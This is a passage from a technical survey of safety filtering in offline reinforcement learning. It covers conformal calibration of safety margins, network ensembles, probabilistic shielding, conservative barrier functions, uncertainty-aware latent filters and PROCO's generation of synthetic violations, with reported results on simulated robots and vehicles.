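Tabbara and colleagues found this dependence on the policy in a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables. The car followed a simple controller that ignored the other vehicles, and switched to a learned safe policy whenever the calibrated value indicated that the predicted next state was unsafe. They calibrated the margin on 10,000 states. A smaller α gives a larger margin and should mean fewer violations, but violations did not fall steadily as α shrank. They suggest this may be because they ran only 50 trials per setting, and because earlier switching put the safe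 policy in situations it had not been trained on.

Their remedy is a second round of trials, which tests the complete switching policy from fresh starting states and applies the Beta formula to whole episodes. This guarantee is more useful because it covers the controller that people would deploy. It no longer holds if the controller, the distribution of starting states or the system's response changes, so safe stops on a dry road, for example, don't bound the failure rate in the rain.

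*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested adjusting the margin to changing conditions during adaptive cruise control and found that well-chosen fixed margins remained competitive.

### Combining several estimates

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can disagree, which gives some warning of errors. Tabbara and colleagues trained five safety-value networks for the overtaking task, each with its own safe policy, and calibrated them separately at α = 6%. The simple controller had a violation in 46% of trials without a filter. With one network as the filter, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%, averaging 8%. With all five together, it was 4%.

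Rates of 2% and 4% are one and two failures in 50 trials, so they don't show that the best single network was better than the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which network is bad. The worst network also had the largest calibrated margin, so in this case it could be identified from calibration. The large margin didn't make it safe, though, and may have made it less safe by triggering its poor safe policy too often.

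The rule for combining the networks matters as much as their number. Tabbara and colleagues let the simple controller continue as long as at least one network classifies the next state as safe, so a single false-safe estimate is enough to prevent an intervention. If each of five networks overstates safety by more than its margin 6% of the time, at least one of them could do so up to 30% of the time. Requiring all five to classify the state as safe would reduce false-safe errors but increase false-unsafe ones. FISOR uses this stricter rule with two networks, training two copies of Q_h and taking the larger hazard. Neither rule helps when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely where the data contain nothing to correct them.

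### What a fixed dataset can calibrate

All these trials need the real system or a good simulator, and an offline learner usually has neither. Held-out recordings can replace some of the trials, but they reveal one kind of error much better than the other.

As with the error counts for FOCAL, a safe continuation from an excluded state is good evidence of a false-unsafe error, but a recorded violation may only reflect a mistake by the policy. If we counted every recorded violation as a false-safe error, calibration would shrink the region towards the states that the behaviour policy kept safe and undo the enlargement that FISOR's expectile is meant to provide.

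Statistical weighting can in principle correct for the change of policy. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration is valid when the calibration data come from the policy being evaluated, and otherwise uses weighted conformal prediction. Each recording is weighted by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old policy was, and these weights become extreme over long episodes. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each action in a 20-step recording, that recording has a weight of about a million, and a few recordings determine the result.

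One-step predictions are easier to check, because every held-out transition contains the true next state. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) puts a calibrated interval around each prediction of a learned dynamics model. The method then computes every state that the system could reach within a fixed number of steps and checks that none breaks the safety rule. Separate intervals for each step would become too wide over a long horizon, so the method calibrates the largest weighted error along a whole trajectory. An offline learner could calibrate such intervals on held-out recordings, but they would be valid for the recorded behaviour and not necessarily for the new policy, because the model may predict the outcomes of the new policy's actions less well.

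Researchers have begun to use calibration in offline learning. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to adapt how conservative an offline learner is. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) pursues distribution-free guarantees for safe offline reinforcement learning, meaning guarantees that don't assume a particular shape for the data distribution, such as a bell curve. Such guarantees can still fail if the distribution changes between calibration and use, and a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour usually changes it.

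### Shielding from data alone

A safety guarantee from recordings alone is possible if the system has a finite number of states and the recordings contain enough visits to them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses the recordings to build a shield, a list of permitted actions for each state. The method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely each transition is.

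They first estimate the probability of each transition from counts, then put an interval around the estimate. Its half-width is

η = √[ ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ],

where N is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for one transition. They choose δ_T so that all the intervals together contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence. For each action, they then assume the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and calculate the best achievable chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield permits the action if this chance is above 1 − θ, with θ set to 0.2 in three of their four test problems and 0.01 in the largest.

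The intervals shrink slowly. Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, has 64 states and four actions. If each action has three possible next states, η is 0.22 with 100 observations per action, 0.07 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. Until enough data accumulate, the shield forbids many safe actions.

The method doesn't carry over directly to FISOR's robots. Even for Wang and Zhang's simple car, the recordings would supply less than one observation per grid point, and an interval computed from one observation covers every possible probability.

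The guarantee applies to each action, not to the whole episode. Galesloot and colleagues do not count risks the policy has already taken, so the policy can repeatedly take the maximum permitted risk. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits an action with just under a 20% chance of disaster if a safe continuation exists. After ten such actions in a row, only about 11% of episodes would still be safe. In states where no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, so the risk can exceed θ.

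In tests, the shield helped most when data were scarce. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and looked at the average reward and the worst ten runs. On a Pacman-style maze with 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With few data on Frozen Lake, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded policies avoided the holes while the unshielded ones sometimes fell in. With more data, the shield's caution no longer reduced performance, and both kinds of policy earned similar rewards.

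*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar model from sampled transitions for a learner that then acts online. It proves that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe under the model's uncertainty. The reward lost by shielding therefore comes from uncertainty in the model and shrinks as the model improves.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

Counting visits to each state isn't practical for continuous systems. A cruder correction is to lower the estimated safety of anything that looks unlike the data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, do this while training CCBF, one of the barriers in the V-OCBF vehicle test. At each safe recorded state, they sample random actions, predict the resulting states with a learned dynamics model, and lower the barrier's value at those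 states, most strongly where it is highest. Other terms in the training loss keep the value high at recorded safe states, so the estimated safe region stays close to the data.

In tests with five controllers on a swimming robot with a speed limit, the filter reduced average normalised cost from 1.49 to 0.59, while average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. The same type of filter without the push raised the cost to 2.34. The two versions shared all other settings, so this is good evidence that the push made the difference on this task. On a hopping robot, the costs were much closer, at 0.31 with the push and 0.39 without.

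The trade-off was clearer in a navigation task based on camera images. With an imitation controller, the filter reduced collisions from 36% of runs to none, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 98% to 86%.

Tabbara and Sibai also ran FISOR on the swimming robot, where it had a cost of only 0.01 but a reward of −0.08. Their filter, combined with a controller that imitated only safe trajectories, had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45. Most of this advantage in reward came from the controller, which had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43 without any filter. Tabbara and Sibai give no formal guarantee for the barrier.

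A related method, from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), counts unfamiliar situations as failures. It applies to robots that see through cameras. A network compresses each image into a short code, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes the code. These predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, the model predicted that a car entering an unseen hazard would jump to a safe position. The method therefore trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, equivalent to a collision. The safety value is computed recursively, so it steers the robot away from both unfamiliar states and states that lead to them.

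Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets the threshold for "unfamiliar", so this step needs no new trials. The guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, meaning those like the recordings, but it doesn't limit how many real dangers the filter misses.

An experiment with a simulated car shows how much the threshold matters. The dataset contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no examples of the forbidden area, so the filter could detect danger only through unfamiliarity. Seo and colleagues compared the learned region with the true one.

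| Threshold | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 4% | 15% |
| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 57% | 2% |

Here the two kinds of error traded off unevenly. Loosening the threshold brought 5% of the safe states back into the estimated region, but also admitted more than half of the unsafe states. Tightening it doubled the errors in which safe states were labelled unsafe, for a gain of one percentage point.

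In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Avoids known failures | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Also avoids unfamiliar situations | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 54% |

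The cruder measure is also affected by randomness that no amount of data would remove. Filtering with it gave the lowest failure rate, but the arm finished the task less often than with no filter. With the better measure, a cautious filter raised the success rate, because dropping the block had been the main reason the arm did not finish the task.

### Generating violations that the data lack

The datasets used for FISOR's benchmark scores contain many violations, but real recordings may have few or none, for instance because an operator stops the robot whenever it gets too close to an obstacle. FISOR's region then fails completely. If h is −1 at every recorded step, every training target also settles at −1, and FISOR classifies all states as feasible.

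*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* presents PROCO, a method that creates the missing examples. A large language model first turns a written description of the rule into a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. PROCO then checks the function on up to 100 real violations kept for this purpose, all of which it should flag. The share of safe data it flags should also stay within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

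PROCO then trains several dynamics models on the recordings and simulates short trajectories from recorded states. It keeps only those that contain a violation according to the cost function, and adds them to the data for V_h and Q_h. For simulated transitions, the target uses the most dangerous next state that any model predicts. The strict cost function also allows the simulations to be short, because a trajectory only has to come near a violation. Short simulations matter most where the dynamics are hard to learn, and in navigation tasks longer ones made the policies less safe.

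The researchers removed all unsafe data from the datasets for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained FISOR with and without PROCO. Without PROCO, FISOR's estimated safe region included everything. Its average normalised cost was 10.70, or 107 per episode, and it exceeded the limit on every task. Plain imitation of the same data, which uses no region, had a cost of 4.44, so using this region was less safe than using none. With PROCO, FISOR's cost fell to 0.60 and it stayed under the limit on 15 tasks, but its reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

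The PROCO paper checks its estimated region against the classifications of a FISOR model trained on the full data, including the violations. PROCO classed almost no states as feasible that the FISOR model classed as infeasible. Since the FISOR model is also an estimate, this doesn't rule out false-safe errors that both models share. It does show that generated violations can replace most of the information lost by leaving out the real ones.

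PROCO's benefit depends on how rare violations are in the recordings. When the researchers put back 10%, 20% or 50% of the unsafe data, PROCO was still much safer than FISOR alone. When they put back all of it, PROCO still lowered the cost but earned less reward than FISOR alone.
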